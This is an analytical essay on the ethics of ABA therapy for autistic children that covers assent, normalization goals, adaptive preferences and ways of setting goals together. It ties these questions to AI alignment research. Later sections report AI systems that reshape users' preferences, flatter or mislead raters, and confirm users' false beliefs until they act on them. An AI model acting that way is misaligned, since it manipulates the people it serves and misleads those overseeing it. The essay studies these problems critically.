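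Leaf and colleagues rely on B. F. Skinner, the psychologist whose work ABA grew out of, to answer the charge that ABA changes who a person is. Skinner defined personality as a repertoire of behavior. They argue that because personality in this sense doesn't cause behavior, changing behavior doesn't change personality. But Skinner's definition seems to support Sinclair, because if a personality is only a pattern of behavior, a therapy that changes the pattern changes the personality.

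### Reform from inside the field

Allen and colleagues accept much of the objection to making people appear typical. They think analysts should address stimming only when it harms the client or others who share the space, and should aim to improve the client's quality of life as the client sees it. Before teaching a child to stay in her seat, they say, an analyst should ask whether the lesson requires sitting or a more flexible arrangement would work. Brian Rodewald's teachers marked him every day on whether he stayed in his seat. Allen and colleagues also want children to learn when to refuse an adult's instruction, partly because a child trained to obey every adult is easier to abuse.

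However, their proposal also allows analysts to work on a behavior that interferes with learning, and interference with learning was the original justification for eye-contact training. An analyst who still accepts that justification could go on teaching eye contact under the new rules. To close this gap, the rules would have to require analysts to show that the particular child learns better when she makes eye contact.

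Other critics want to abolish ABA. Graber and Graber answered them in 2023 by distinguishing problems that careful practice could correct from problems that would remain in any form of ABA. According to a summary by Behaviorist Book Club, a training provider, they considered many of the documented wrongs correctable, including normalization goals (making someone look or act more like non-autistic people), poor assessment and clients' lack of influence over their treatment. This is a good answer to critics who reject the methods because the goals were bad, but it doesn't address the objection that using rewards to steer a child is wrong in itself.

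*Listening with Humility* (Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Grabers have since suggested that therapists add skills instead of removing autistic behavior. This advice would rule out training a child to keep her hands still, but it wouldn't rule out every normalization goal, because a therapist can easily describe five seconds of eye contact as a new skill.

Leaf and colleagues say that analysts must include clients in choosing goals when possible, and otherwise a parent or other proxy. But they don't want analysts to defer completely. If a client cares only about getting better at video games, the analyst should help him find other goals as well. When a disagreement persists, the analyst can refer the family elsewhere, but this doesn't help a child who objects to a goal that his parents and the analyst agree on.

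Allen and colleagues would give the child more power through assent, which is a person's willingness to take part, shown in words or behavior, when someone else gives legal consent. They want analysts to seek assent even when no rule requires it, and to respect its withdrawal during a session. The field has little practice at this. In a review they cite, only 28 of 187 behavior-analytic studies with assent procedures described them in detail. Assent gives a child more control over the session than over its purpose. She may happily play a game without knowing that the therapist designed it to reduce her flapping, which is why Allen and colleagues want assent to be informed.

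In a paper by Mathur and colleagues, two behavior analysts exchanged written questions with Nick Chown and Elsa Suckle, scholars of critical autism studies, a field led by autistic people that examines how society shapes their lives. Chown and Suckle rejected as "wrong-headed" the claim that an ABA that affirmed neurodiversity would no longer be ABA, but they objected to much current practice. A therapist who trains a child to keep "quiet hands," for example, may record less stimming as a success without noticing that the child has lost a way to calm down or concentrate. When the analysts asked how to measure a good outcome across many clinics, Chown and Suckle said that they knew of no standard measure and that researchers must first find out what well-being means to autistic people.

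The practical steps that came out of this exchange would give autistic people more say than the other replies would. Autistic people would be equal partners in research and would help design training and treatment programs, and analysts would consider changing the environment before changing the client. But nothing obliges a clinic to take these steps. None of the four participants claimed to represent their field, and they call the absence of any nonspeaking autistic person their largest limitation.

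Three of them also helped write Jackson-Perry, Suckle and colleagues (2025), *A Tactful Prompt*, which proposes a joint field called Critical Behavioral Studies that would reject masking and compliance as measures of success. They warn of "neurodiversity-lite," in which providers adopt the movement's vocabulary without changing their practice. They also point out that the 40-hour course for technicians contains nothing about autism. Parents can check for neurodiversity-lite by reading the treatment plan. If it lists eye contact or still hands as a target without a reason specific to the child, the clinic hasn't answered the objection to the goal.

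### When a harmless behavior draws bullying

Suppose a nine-year-old boy flaps his hands when he is excited, and his classmates mimic him and shove him at lunch. The flapping hurts nobody, but the shoving might stop if he stopped flapping.

Ne'eman's article is ambiguous about this case. His rule allows an exception when it is necessary to prevent harm, and doesn't say the harm must come from the behavior itself. Elsewhere, he speaks of "intrinsic harm" and condemns enforcing typical appearance "solely to avoid stigma." Being shoved is worse than stigma, so the exception could apply. Even then, changing the boy's behavior would have to be the least onerous way to protect him, and there are usually easier ones. The school can supervise lunch and discipline the children who shove him, which requires nothing of him. Most schools would do this for a child bullied over his accent, and few would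 send him to therapy to lose it.

Hiding also makes things harder for other children, because each child who learns to keep still in public makes flapping a little rarer there, and the next child who flaps stands out more. But that is no reason to leave the boy unprotected. Schools often fail to stop bullying, or take months to do it, and telling him to put up with it until his classmates become more tolerant would make him suffer for a cause he never chose.

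If the adults can't stop the bullying quickly, they can tell the boy frankly how some children react and what he could do about it. He could squeeze something in his pocket at lunch and flap at home, explain the flapping to his classmates, or carry on as before. The two sides are close on this point. Leaf and colleagues want clients to be able to choose whether to adapt, and the Autistic Self Advocacy Network favors giving people neutral social information and letting them decide how to use it. They would disagree if the boy chose to carry on and the therapist made reduced flapping a target anyway.

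The adults should also track whether the shoving stops and how the boy feels about school. If they count how often he flaps his hands instead, they could report success when he sits still but eats alone.

This solution doesn't work for a child who can't understand the explanation. He can't decide to hold back at lunch and flap at home, so training may suppress the flapping everywhere, and he may have no way of saying how that hurts him. The case for training him to stop is therefore weaker than it is for the boy who can choose, even though he may be less able to defend himself. A child who needs that much support usually already has an adult nearby who can deal with the bullies.

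## The case for the treated person's own judgment, now and later

A boy who can decide when to hold back his flapping doesn't need his parents, his therapist or the autistic community to decide for him. Adults make most choices about their own behavior, partly because they live with the results and partly because they usually know their own lives best. Autistic people also differ too much for any group to answer for all of them. One man may want to practice eye contact for job interviews, while another wants his colleagues to stop expecting it. If the first man's judgment settles the matter, a therapist may help him pass completely as non-autistic, but the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's rule against making people indistinguishable from others, read literally, would forbid this even at his request.

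The BACB's *Ethics Code for Behavior Analysts* (2020) defines the client as the person who directly receives the service, and parents normally count as "stakeholders." Analysts should protect the client's welfare and rights above everyone else's and promote the client's self-determination. But research practice has been very different. Allen and colleagues cite a review of 141 studies that addressed social validity, only eight of which let participants choose between interventions. In another review they cite, researchers asked young children what they thought of a service in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Yet people generally like to choose, sometimes even when their options are worse than what they would otherwise get.

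An adult who can explain what she wants can set her own goals. A surrogate consents for toddlers and for adults who can't explain what they want, so their own say depends on assent.

### Reading assent in people who do not speak

In September 2021, the certification board added a definition of assent that covers both vocal and nonvocal behavior to its code, according to the list of changes in BACB's *Ethics Codes*. Analysts must obtain assent "when applicable," and the code's standard for research says "when relevant." *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* describes a hypothetical researcher who assesses extremely dangerous behavior and can't tell whether "when relevant" covers her patients.

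A therapist has to work out what willingness looks like in each person. Lipshin, in *What Is Assent in ABA Intervention* (2025), suggests watching whether a learner comes over when the teacher gets the materials out, leans toward the task, starts it without a prompt, smiles, or stays at the table after the task ends. Turning away, leaving the table and sweeping the materials onto the floor are signs of withdrawal. For toilet training, *Before the Potty Party* gives the examples of a child who walks into the bathroom unprompted and one who sticks a happy or sad face on a picture of the bathroom.

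Lipshin also proposes that analysts reread their old assessments and replace "escape" with "withdrawing assent." Analysts have long used "escape" as a technical term for behavior that gets a person out of a task. A standard response was escape extinction, in which the therapist keeps the demand in place however much the child protests, so that protesting stops working. If the protest is a refusal, escape extinction means ignoring it until the child gives up. Lipshin would include aggression and self-injury among the possible refusals. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* concludes that honoring assent would end the field's reliance on escape extinction, and cites a review of 39 studies of ways to manage such behavior without it.

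After a child withdraws assent, the therapist may return to the task later and may go on making demands, as Lipshin says explicitly. The law requires a guardian's consent but not a child's assent, as Allen and colleagues note. They want analysts to decide in advance what counts as withdrawal for each client, to check for assent before physically guiding anyone, and to set a point at which the session ends. The therapist would then use records of withdrawals to change the task, the timing, the staff or the goal. A therapist may also override a withdrawal for safety, for example to keep Jonah Lutz from running into traffic after he pulls his hand away. *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* would allow other exceptions only for an "overwhelmingly compelling reason," which can include serious harm to a person's long-term quality of life.

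Some analysts think even this goes too far. *Assent in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a preprint, warns that "assent-based ABA" will deprive clients of chances to learn and may conflict with their caregivers' wishes. The worry is reasonable, since a child who is allowed to leave every hard lesson could miss something she needs, but the loss isn't inevitable. *Defining and applying assent and assent withdrawal procedures* (Beadle and Tirella, 2023) describes a program in which children could opt out of teaching, and staff treated each attempt to escape as feedback on the lesson. Withdrawals of assent fell to zero a month while the children went on gaining skills.

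### Why taking part is not endorsement

The fall to zero could mean that the lessons had become enjoyable. But a therapist who ignored every refusal might eventually record zero too, because the children would have stopped refusing. The number is therefore reassuring only if staff let children leave, and even then only about the lessons, not their purpose.

*Generalized target behavior reductions and maintenance of effects* (2025) illustrates the gap between agreeing to take part and agreeing with the goal. Its three autistic participants were adolescents at a private school based on ABA, and the researchers wanted to reduce behavior that interfered with learning and that the students seemed to do for its own sake. They inferred assent because each student entered the research room without physical help. Two of the three also nodded or said yes. Walking into a room is decent evidence that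 a student doesn't mind being there, but no evidence that he wants to do less of something he likes. After years of ABA, he may also have learned to go where adults direct him.

The same is true in friendlier settings. In *Play-Based Naturalistic Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Intervention* (2026), staff began each session with a question such as "Want to come and play?" and would have stopped if a child had objected. None objected, but the children had agreed only to play. Allen and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which autistic adults said that as children they hadn't understood why they were in therapy, or even that they were in it.

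Rewards make it harder to tell whether someone who cooperates with a therapy approves of it. A girl may sit through eye-contact practice for the tokens even if she considers it pointless. Allen and colleagues likewise doubt that assent is genuine when researchers encourage it with attention.

Refusals are more informative about goals, provided someone records them in enough detail. Lipshin recommends noting the task, the instructor and the place each time. If a girl works happily with a therapist on everything except eye contact, and leaves whenever that begins, the most likely explanation is that she dislikes making eye contact. In *Evaluation of Assent Withdrawal Training for Board Certified Behavior Analysts* (2026), all the analysts who took part learned to identify withdrawal of assent and change what they were doing in response. But knowing what the girl dislikes doesn't show what she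 would want if she understood what the practice was for.

### "They will thank us"

Parents often justify overriding a child's refusal by saying she will be grateful as an adult. She may hate having her teeth brushed now, but she will be glad of it at twenty. Many adults are grateful for lessons they resisted, and a three-year-old who always had the last word would miss much of her education. Relying on her later judgment also seems to respect her as an individual, since the treated person herself is the final judge.

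Former clients' judgments of ABA are mixed. The adults in the 2022 study credited it with some lasting benefits, including communication, which one of them called the "gift of speech." But they put more emphasis on lasting harm to their mental health and their sense of control over their own bodies. Someone can be grateful for learning to speak and angry about being taught to make eye contact, so it makes sense to ask about each goal separately. People like Jonah Lutz can't give a judgment at all.

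Therapy may also change the preferences by which the adult later judges it. A child who spends years earning praise for acting typical may come to value acting that way, either because she has discovered that she likes the company it brings or because everyone she loved rewarded it. We could not tell which from her thanks. If later approval were enough to justify an intervention, interventions that reshaped people's values more thoroughly would be easier to justify. Later disapproval can have outside causes too. A man who remembered his therapy as dull may come to see it as abuse after he meets other autistic adults, either because they helped him understand what happened or because he adopted their view.

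### An example with numbers

Suppose that a girl values acting typical at −1 before training and at +1 afterward, and values being left alone at 0 both before and after. Before training, she would rather be left alone, because 0 is more than −1, but afterward she is glad she was trained, because +1 is more than 0. She has made no mistake in reasoning at either time.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems. In the usual mathematical model, a fixed function determines how much reward a system earns for each action. Carroll and colleagues let that function depend on the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change that state. The same action can then be good when judged from one state of mind and bad when judged from another.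 They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best from every state of mind she could reach. They compare eight ways to choose a course of action in such situations, five of which are easy to apply to the girl.

| Preferences that count | Choice for the girl | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has before training | Leave her alone | Can block changes she would come to value |
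| Those she has at the end | Train her | Favors changing her mind by any available means |
| Those she has at each moment | Train her, if enough time follows | Long contentment can outweigh any early objection |
| Those she would have had without training | Leave her alone, if she would still dislike acting typical | Gives up on helping her develop in ways she otherwise wouldn't |
| Both earlier and later ones, which must agree | Leave her alone | Often permits nothing |

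If success is judged moment by moment, the choice depends on how many years are counted. If training takes a year, she scores −1 that year and +1 in every year after it. The total is 0 after two years and +1 after three, so training beats leaving her alone if at least three years are counted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person can move from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the unchanged one could be, a system that maximizes satisfaction at each moment will always bring about the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

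Sticking to what she wanted at the start, which may seem safest, would also rule out toothbrushing and can trap people. In one of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns a user's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, so it goes on encouraging them. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent a system from changing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

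That leaves the cautious rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences. For the girl, training scores −1 by her earlier preferences and doing nothing scores 0, so the system leaves her alone. Nobody can then say that it made her worse off by her own standards, but one strong objection from any state of mind she might reach is enough to block an action. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings inaction would be the only option to pass.

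The rule's result also depends on which option is the default. Suppose the girl's school already trains every autistic pupil, and someone proposes to stop. The rule now requires both sets of her preferences to favor stopping. Her later ones don't, so the training continues, even though the numbers are the same as before. In ABA the default is often treatment, because a doctor has recommended it and an insurer has approved the hours.

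The numbers also don't show whether an influence was good or bad. The same −1 and +1 could describe a boy who hates piano lessons and grows up to love the piano, or a man whom a recommendation system turns into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would approve of the lessons but object to the recommendations, because of how each person came to change.

### AI systems that can change what users want

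Designers of AI systems have to choose among these rules, even if they don't realize it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommendation system trained to collect clicks over a long period is scored by what its users want at each moment, so it can raise its score by making them want things that are easier to supply. Developers commonly train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading a response. This is closer to judging by final preferences, and it can reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading the rater. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives, but not all. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and only a system that plans further ahead will account for the resulting loss of trust.

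A lack of regret can be weak evidence that a change was good for the person. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI models, found users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had confirmed, for example by ending relationships, moving house or confronting supposed conspirators. Most still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI did sometimes regret it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me." The researchers could detect regret only if users mentioned it to the AI, so they probably missed some. But a person who still believes in the conspiracy sees no reason to regret acting on it, so a follow-up survey would count him as satisfied.

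*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers which changes should count when people's moral judgments shift from one round of questions to the next. An AI should follow the new view if someone has thought the matter through and changed her mind, but it might ignore a change that came from inattention. Developers would therefore need to know why a preference changed, which they can't learn from the answers alone.

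Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would let a system pursue a person's well-being only if she would largely approve of the whole course of events by the preferences she ends up with. Alone, this condition would have the same flaw as "they will thank us," so they also limit how much the system may influence her preferences. At each step, they would measure the distance between her expected preferences with the system and those under some baseline. They would cap both each distance and the sum of all the distances.

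If distance is the difference between scores, training moves the girl by 2, so a maximum below 2 forbids it. But the limit would equally forbid the piano lessons, and because the distances add up, a change that lasts ten years counts ten times as much toward the limit as one that lasts one year. Teachers usually hope for lasting change. Kanwal and Tran partly allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so that one might compare an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where a person's existing path reflects discrimination or addiction.

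Another of their conditions is more useful here. A system must not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. If the girl comes to value acting typical because adults have wrongly told her that nobody will befriend her otherwise, her new preference is based on an error that someone could correct. This condition doesn't require anyone to decide whether acting typical is good. It can't settle every case, though, because she might know all the facts and still value acting typical because of years of praise. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that someone must still decide which changes are improvements.

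### Adaptive preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to limited options. The person doesn't notice the adjustment, which makes it different from a deliberate decision to make the best of things. If the fox has stopped wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, his contentment is a poor reason to keep them out of reach.

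Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the treatment of women. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in an Indian village that had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government program encouraged them to see it differently. A government that relied on their satisfaction would have left them without clean water. Nussbaum therefore judges people's circumstances against a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, that everyone should have whether or not they ask for them.

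This reasoning is risky for disabled people, many of whom say that their lives are good. A skeptic can reply that they have merely adapted, and then nothing they say will count as evidence. Elizabeth Barnes objected to this in a 2009 paper on disability and adaptive preference and again in *The Minority Body* (2016). The villagers' contentment looks suspect because everyone agrees that thirst is bad. But people disagree about whether disability is bad in itself, so a skeptic who dismisses disabled people's testimony as adaptation to something bad has assumed the conclusion. Barnes adds that the same reasoning would let people dismiss a gay man's contentment in a hostile society. Few would now accept that he would rather be straight and has only talked himself out of it.

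Barnes doesn't deny that adaptive preferences exist. Her argument in *The Minority Body* is about physical disability, so it doesn't automatically extend to autism. It also doesn't cover someone who gives no testimony. But it applies well to an autistic woman who says she likes her life and her flapping. A clinician can't dismiss her view as an adaptation merely because he thinks she would be better off without autism.

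The same argument applies to a man who is glad he learned to pass as non-autistic. His critics may say that he has adapted to a world that punishes people for flapping, and they may be right. But if their only evidence is that passing is bad for people, they are making the skeptic's mistake. Autistic critics of ABA can't consistently accept the woman's testimony as knowledge and dismiss the man's as a sign of damage.

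Evidence about how someone came to a preference is fairer, because one can gather it without first deciding what she ought to want. It helps to know whether she has tried the alternative and whether she could change her mind without being punished. An autistic man's approval of passing as non-autistic means little if his employer would fire him for flapping his hands. It means much more if he moves to an office where nobody minds and still prefers to pass. The same test can give reason to doubt someone's contentment with a disability. A young man who has never used a speech device may seem happy without one, but his family could let him try one for a few months, free to stop whenever he likes. His choice after the trial would be better evidence than his present calm or a prediction that he will be grateful. Such trials don't work for interventions that can't be undone, and the effects of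 years of therapy in early childhood are hard to undo.

### Whose ratings count in health economics

Health agencies have had to make a similar choice when deciding how to spend their budgets. To compare treatments for different illnesses, economists score each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. One method is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good to them as ten years with a certain condition. If the answer is six, the condition scores 0.6. Multiplying the score by the number of years spent in that state gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

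Patients often rate their own condition higher than members of the public do when imagining it, partly because healthy people think about what they would lose and underestimate how well they would cope. Patients may also have lowered their expectations or be comparing themselves with sicker people. Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2006 that former colostomy patients, whose bowels doctors had since reconnected, rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Both groups had lived with a colostomy, so experience alone doesn't determine which rating is right.

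Using patients' higher ratings helps patients in some cases but not others, because it strengthens the case for keeping disabled people alive and weakens the case for paying to change them. Suppose the public scores a condition at 0.6 and patients score it at 0.8. Curing someone for ten years gains 4 QALYs by the public's ratings but only 2 by the patients'. Keeping the same person alive for ten more years without curing the condition gains 6 QALYs by the public's ratings and 8 by the patients'.

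Health agencies differ on whose ratings of health they use. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally has patients describe their own health on a standard questionnaire, then scores the answers with values from a sample of the public. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency prefers ratings by people who have the condition. The usual argument for the public's ratings is that taxpayers fund the service and any of them might need it. Another is that using patients' ratings could be unfair to those who cope well, because they could lose their claim to treatment.

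These arguments are about dividing a shared budget. They might help an insurer decide how much autism therapy to cover, but they don't justify letting strangers decide what a particular child should learn. The English method would be especially awkward for that purpose, because an autistic person would report how much eye contact hurts and people who have never felt that pain would decide how much it matters.

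## The case for setting objectives together

Autistic people and the people who want a child to make eye contact could decide together how much an autistic person's pain matters, rather than leaving that to strangers. Parents, autistic adults and autistic children each know something the others don't, so pooling their knowledge could lead to better goals. People may also accept a decision that goes against them more readily if they had a real chance to change it.

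Participatory design gives the people a system will affect a share in decisions about its design. It began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union and the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked to give factory workers a say in the computer systems their employers were introducing. The workers wanted influence over what the systems were for as well as how they operated.

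### How much power participants have

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, ranked its forms on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She called the second-lowest rung "therapy" because officials there treat people's objections as a problem to be cured in the people, instead of changing the plan. A clinician who attributed an autistic adult's criticism of ABA to autism would be doing the same.

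Four degrees of participation matter most for setting an objective.

| Degree | What participants do | Who can change the objective | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted | Answer questions or comment on a draft | The designers alone | Usually after they have drafted it |
| Advising | Meet regularly and recommend changes | The designers, after hearing the advice | Before and during the work |
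| Co-designing | Propose, draft and decide with the designers | Both, jointly | From the start, before anyone has fixed it |
| Holding a veto | Approve or refuse what the designers propose | The designers, but participants can block the change | Before adoption, and at any later review |

Suppose a clinic plans to teach eye contact to preschoolers. It could consult autistic adults, as the UN disability convention requires governments to do. If most of them object, the clinic may drop the goal or just switch to nicer rewards. An advisory board could object earlier and more than once, but it would have no more power to stop the clinic. Co-designers would start by asking what the children need help with, and eye contact might never come up.

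People who hold only a veto can reject what others propose but can't propose anything better. A veto also favors whatever is already happening, as does the cautious rule for changing people's preferences. Some communities hold vetoes over research. The Navajo Nation's own review board must approve studies of its people, and in 2002 the Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic research.

### A project that autistic people helped run

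The Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education (AASPIRE) is a US research group that the physician Christina Nicolaidis and the autistic researcher Dora Raymaker founded in 2006. Its members include autistic adults, academics, family members and clinicians, and autistic partners take part from choosing the topic to publishing the results. The group has held meetings by text chat because some members communicate better in writing. To make decisions, members rate each proposal from one to five, where one means full support and five means they will block it. Autistic partners therefore help with drafting and have something close to a veto.

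One of AASPIRE's main projects was about medical care. The group built a website for autistic patients and their doctors, including a questionnaire that turns a patient's answers into a letter about what would help, such as dimmer lights or written instructions. Much of the change is up to the doctor, whereas a conventional autism study might have tried to make patients behave more typically in the doctor's office.

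The outcome measures changed along with the objective. Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues (2016) asked patients how many barriers to care they faced, how confident they were in managing their health care and how satisfied they were with communication. About 170 autistic adults tried the toolkit, and a month later their average number of barriers had fallen from about four to just under three, with smaller improvements on the other two measures.

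The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. It also can't show that the same toolkit would have done worse if doctors alone had designed it, but they might well have chosen a different target. The project is a less certain guide to therapy for young children, who can't join a text chat or block a proposal.

### The federal autism plan of 2026

The Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee (IACC) advises the US health secretary on autism research and services, mainly by writing a strategic plan. Its charter requires at least three autistic members and three parents or guardians, according to Axios' *RFK Jr. taps vaccine critics for federal autism advisory panel* (2026). These members advise the secretary, while the committee only consults the rest of the public.

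The committee took about two years to develop the 2023 plan. An Autism Speaks official told Disability Scoop that it asked the public about priorities before drafting and went through two drafts (*After Uproar, Feds Back Off Rushed Effort To Approve New Autism Plan*, 2026). Members then approved the plan 39 to 1, according to Disability Scoop's *Federal Autism Panel Approves New Strategic Plan* (2023).

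Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. appointed new public members to the committee in January 2026. After a meeting that spring, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (2026) complained that the agenda had come out late and had too little detail for anyone to comment on the committee's proposals. In July, the committee released a 336-page draft it had developed in private and gave the public four days to respond. Judith Ursitti of the Profound Autism Alliance told Disability Scoop that many caregivers of people with profound autism can't even shower every four days.

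Under a new provision in federal law, the plan should inform the National Institutes of Health's budget for autism research. The draft proposed raising annual federal autism spending from $390.4 million to $747.4 million, as Respaut (2026) reported in *Kennedy advisers propose doubling US autism spending on care, family support*.

Seven organizations asked for 90 days to comment on the federal autism committee's strategic plan. They included the Autistic Self Advocacy Network and the National Council on Severe Autism, which are on opposite sides of the ABA dispute. The committee allowed 30 days. Its chair, Sylvia Fogel, said that a 90-day period could delay the committee's legal duties, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Federal autism committee extends public comment period for strategic plan*.

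Lord (2026) reports in *Washington weighs in on autism and employment discrimination* that the committee adopted the plan on August 27. Several members said the last 4,100 pages of public comments, nearly half the total, had reached them only the day before. At a minute a page, reading them would have taken 68 hours. According to a joint statement that Allred (2026) posted in *While the IACC Strategic Plan Passed, Our Community Remains Deeply Concerned*, staff said they had the resources to look only for recurring themes. A search for recurring themes tends to miss objections that few people raise, even good ones. One federal member objected that the process was inaccessible to people who need longer to take in information. Others suggested having AI read the comments aloud.

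Fogel's defense was that families and autistic people had raised concerns for years, sometimes decades, without anyone acting on them, and that taking part has to include getting a response. The health department said that two decades of public comments had informed the draft. This is reasonable because people shouldn't have to repeat themselves every time a committee rewrites its plan. But we can't tell from old comments whether the people who wrote them would accept proposals they had never seen.

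A bad procedure can still give people some of what they want. Ursitti was glad that the draft addressed profound autism, which no earlier plan had done, and the National Council on Severe Autism (2026) supported much of the plan while objecting to how the committee had produced it. *Major Autism Organizations Criticize IACC Process* (Pitney, 2026) lists the 12 organizations that signed the joint statement. They acknowledged that they were divided on parts of the plan but agreed about the procedure, which suggests that opponents in the autism dispute can sometimes agree on how to make decisions before they resolve their other disagreements.

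### How the rule decides the result

Even with plenty of time, people who disagree need a rule for turning their views into a decision. Suppose 100 people rate a proposed goal, such as teaching eye contact, on a scale from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favor). The 60 parents and 30 clinicians in the group rate it +1, and the 10 autistic adults rate it −2.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
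|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (60 × 1 + 30 × 1 + 10 × −2) ÷ 100 | +0.7, so adopt the goal |
| Equal weight for each group | (1 + 1 − 2) ÷ 3 | 0, a tie |
| Veto for autistic adults | Their rating is below 0 | Reject the goal |

The ratings are the same in every row, but the two averages differ in how much weight they give the autistic adults. If their share of the total weight is *w*, the result is (1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × (−2), or 1 − 3*w*. The goal passes whenever their share is below one-third. Their share is one-tenth in the plain average and exactly one-third when the three groups are weighted equally.

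Whoever chooses the groups can therefore determine the outcome. Merging parents and clinicians into one group of non-autistic adults gives the autistic adults half the weight, and the result falls to −0.5. Splitting the clinicians into behavior analysts and speech therapists makes four groups, and the result rises to +0.25. Some people also belong to more than one group, like the twelve autistic parents in the Canadian survey.

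The plain average counts every participant equally, but it lets a side gain influence by recruiting more supporters. Giving each group equal weight prevents that, but it gives one autistic adult six times the influence of one parent. A veto protects the people who would bear the discomfort, but it can also block a goal that some of them want. If three of the ten autistic adults favored the goal, someone would have to decide whether the other seven could veto it on behalf of all ten. The autistic adults in this example also aren't the children in therapy, so even a veto for the "affected group" relies on some people to speak for others.

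Voting on the rule doesn't avoid the problem. If everyone backs the rule that produces the result they want, the plain average wins by 90 votes to 10, or by two to one if each group has a single vote, but it loses if the autistic adults can veto it. Each way of choosing the rule favors one side before anyone votes. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, call this a bootstrapping problem, following Jon Elster, because no founding procedure can get its authority from a procedure that doesn't exist yet.

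Some reasons for choosing a rule are still better than others. People can agree on a rule before they know the ratings, when it is harder to pick the one that suits them. They can also give more weight to those who would suffer most if the decision were wrong. Giving them more weight supports a veto over drilling eye contact much more than a veto over teaching a child to stop at the curb, because the child could also be harmed by not learning to stop.

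AI developers often choose a rule without discussing it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes this complaint about the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. According to the paper, this method aims at average preferences, and people often call it democratic even though it smooths over legitimate differences between groups.

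### Choosing whose ratings train a model

Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) made the choice of whose judgment counts explicit in *Jury Learning*. Software that detects abusive comments usually learns from labels that people have attached to examples, using the majority's label when people disagree. In jury learning, the system learns to predict how each labeler would judge a new comment. A developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example one with more women because women are often targets of abuse, and the system combines the predicted judgments of labelers who fit that makeup. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

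With the ratings above, a jury of seven parents, four clinicians and one autistic adult would give the eye-contact goal an average of +0.75. A jury of six autistic adults and six others would give it −0.5. The developer still chooses the jurors in jury learning, although the method makes that choice visible.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used a lottery with quotas, as many citizens' assemblies do, to choose whose preferences would train a model. The lottery drew a panel of 145 from 1,394 people who had compared chatbot answers for an existing dataset. The panel roughly matched US adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status and employment. Sana and colleagues then trained one copy of a Llama model on the panel's comparisons, giving each member equal influence, and another on everyone's comparisons.

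An AI judge compared the models' answers to 3,000 questions about principles that a separate sample of Americans had drafted. The panel's model beat the full pool's 61.8 percent of the time, although it was trained on only about a tenth as many comparisons. A model trained on everyone's comparisons, with more weight given to people who had a better chance of selection, won only 52 percent of the time. So the choice of raters can measurably change how a model behaves.

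The lottery can only correct for traits the organizers measure. Disability wasn't one of the seven traits, so the lottery didn't ensure that disabled people had a place on the panel. Only 56 of the 145 panelists came from the US part of the dataset, even though the panel was meant to resemble the US public. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for people's values.

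### Letting the public draft the principles

The principles in that test came from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 project by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train a model to judge its own answers by them. For this project, the organizers invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the organizers used to produce 75 principles. One was that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

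The organizers used software to sort participants into groups by how they voted. A statement scored well only if every group supported it, however popular it was overall. The score is roughly the product of the shares who agreed in each group. If parents, clinicians and autistic adults formed separate groups, the eye-contact goal would score 100% × 100% × 0%, or zero, so the method would work much like a veto. If the software found only one group, the goal would have 90 percent support and would probably pass. At the autism rate for US eight-year-olds, a sample of 1,000 would include about 32 autistic people, probably too few to form their own group.

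Anthropic found that the resulting model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles, and about as capable. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes this as evidence that alignment can be more democratic, but points out that the chosen principles would govern the model even for users who had rejected them.

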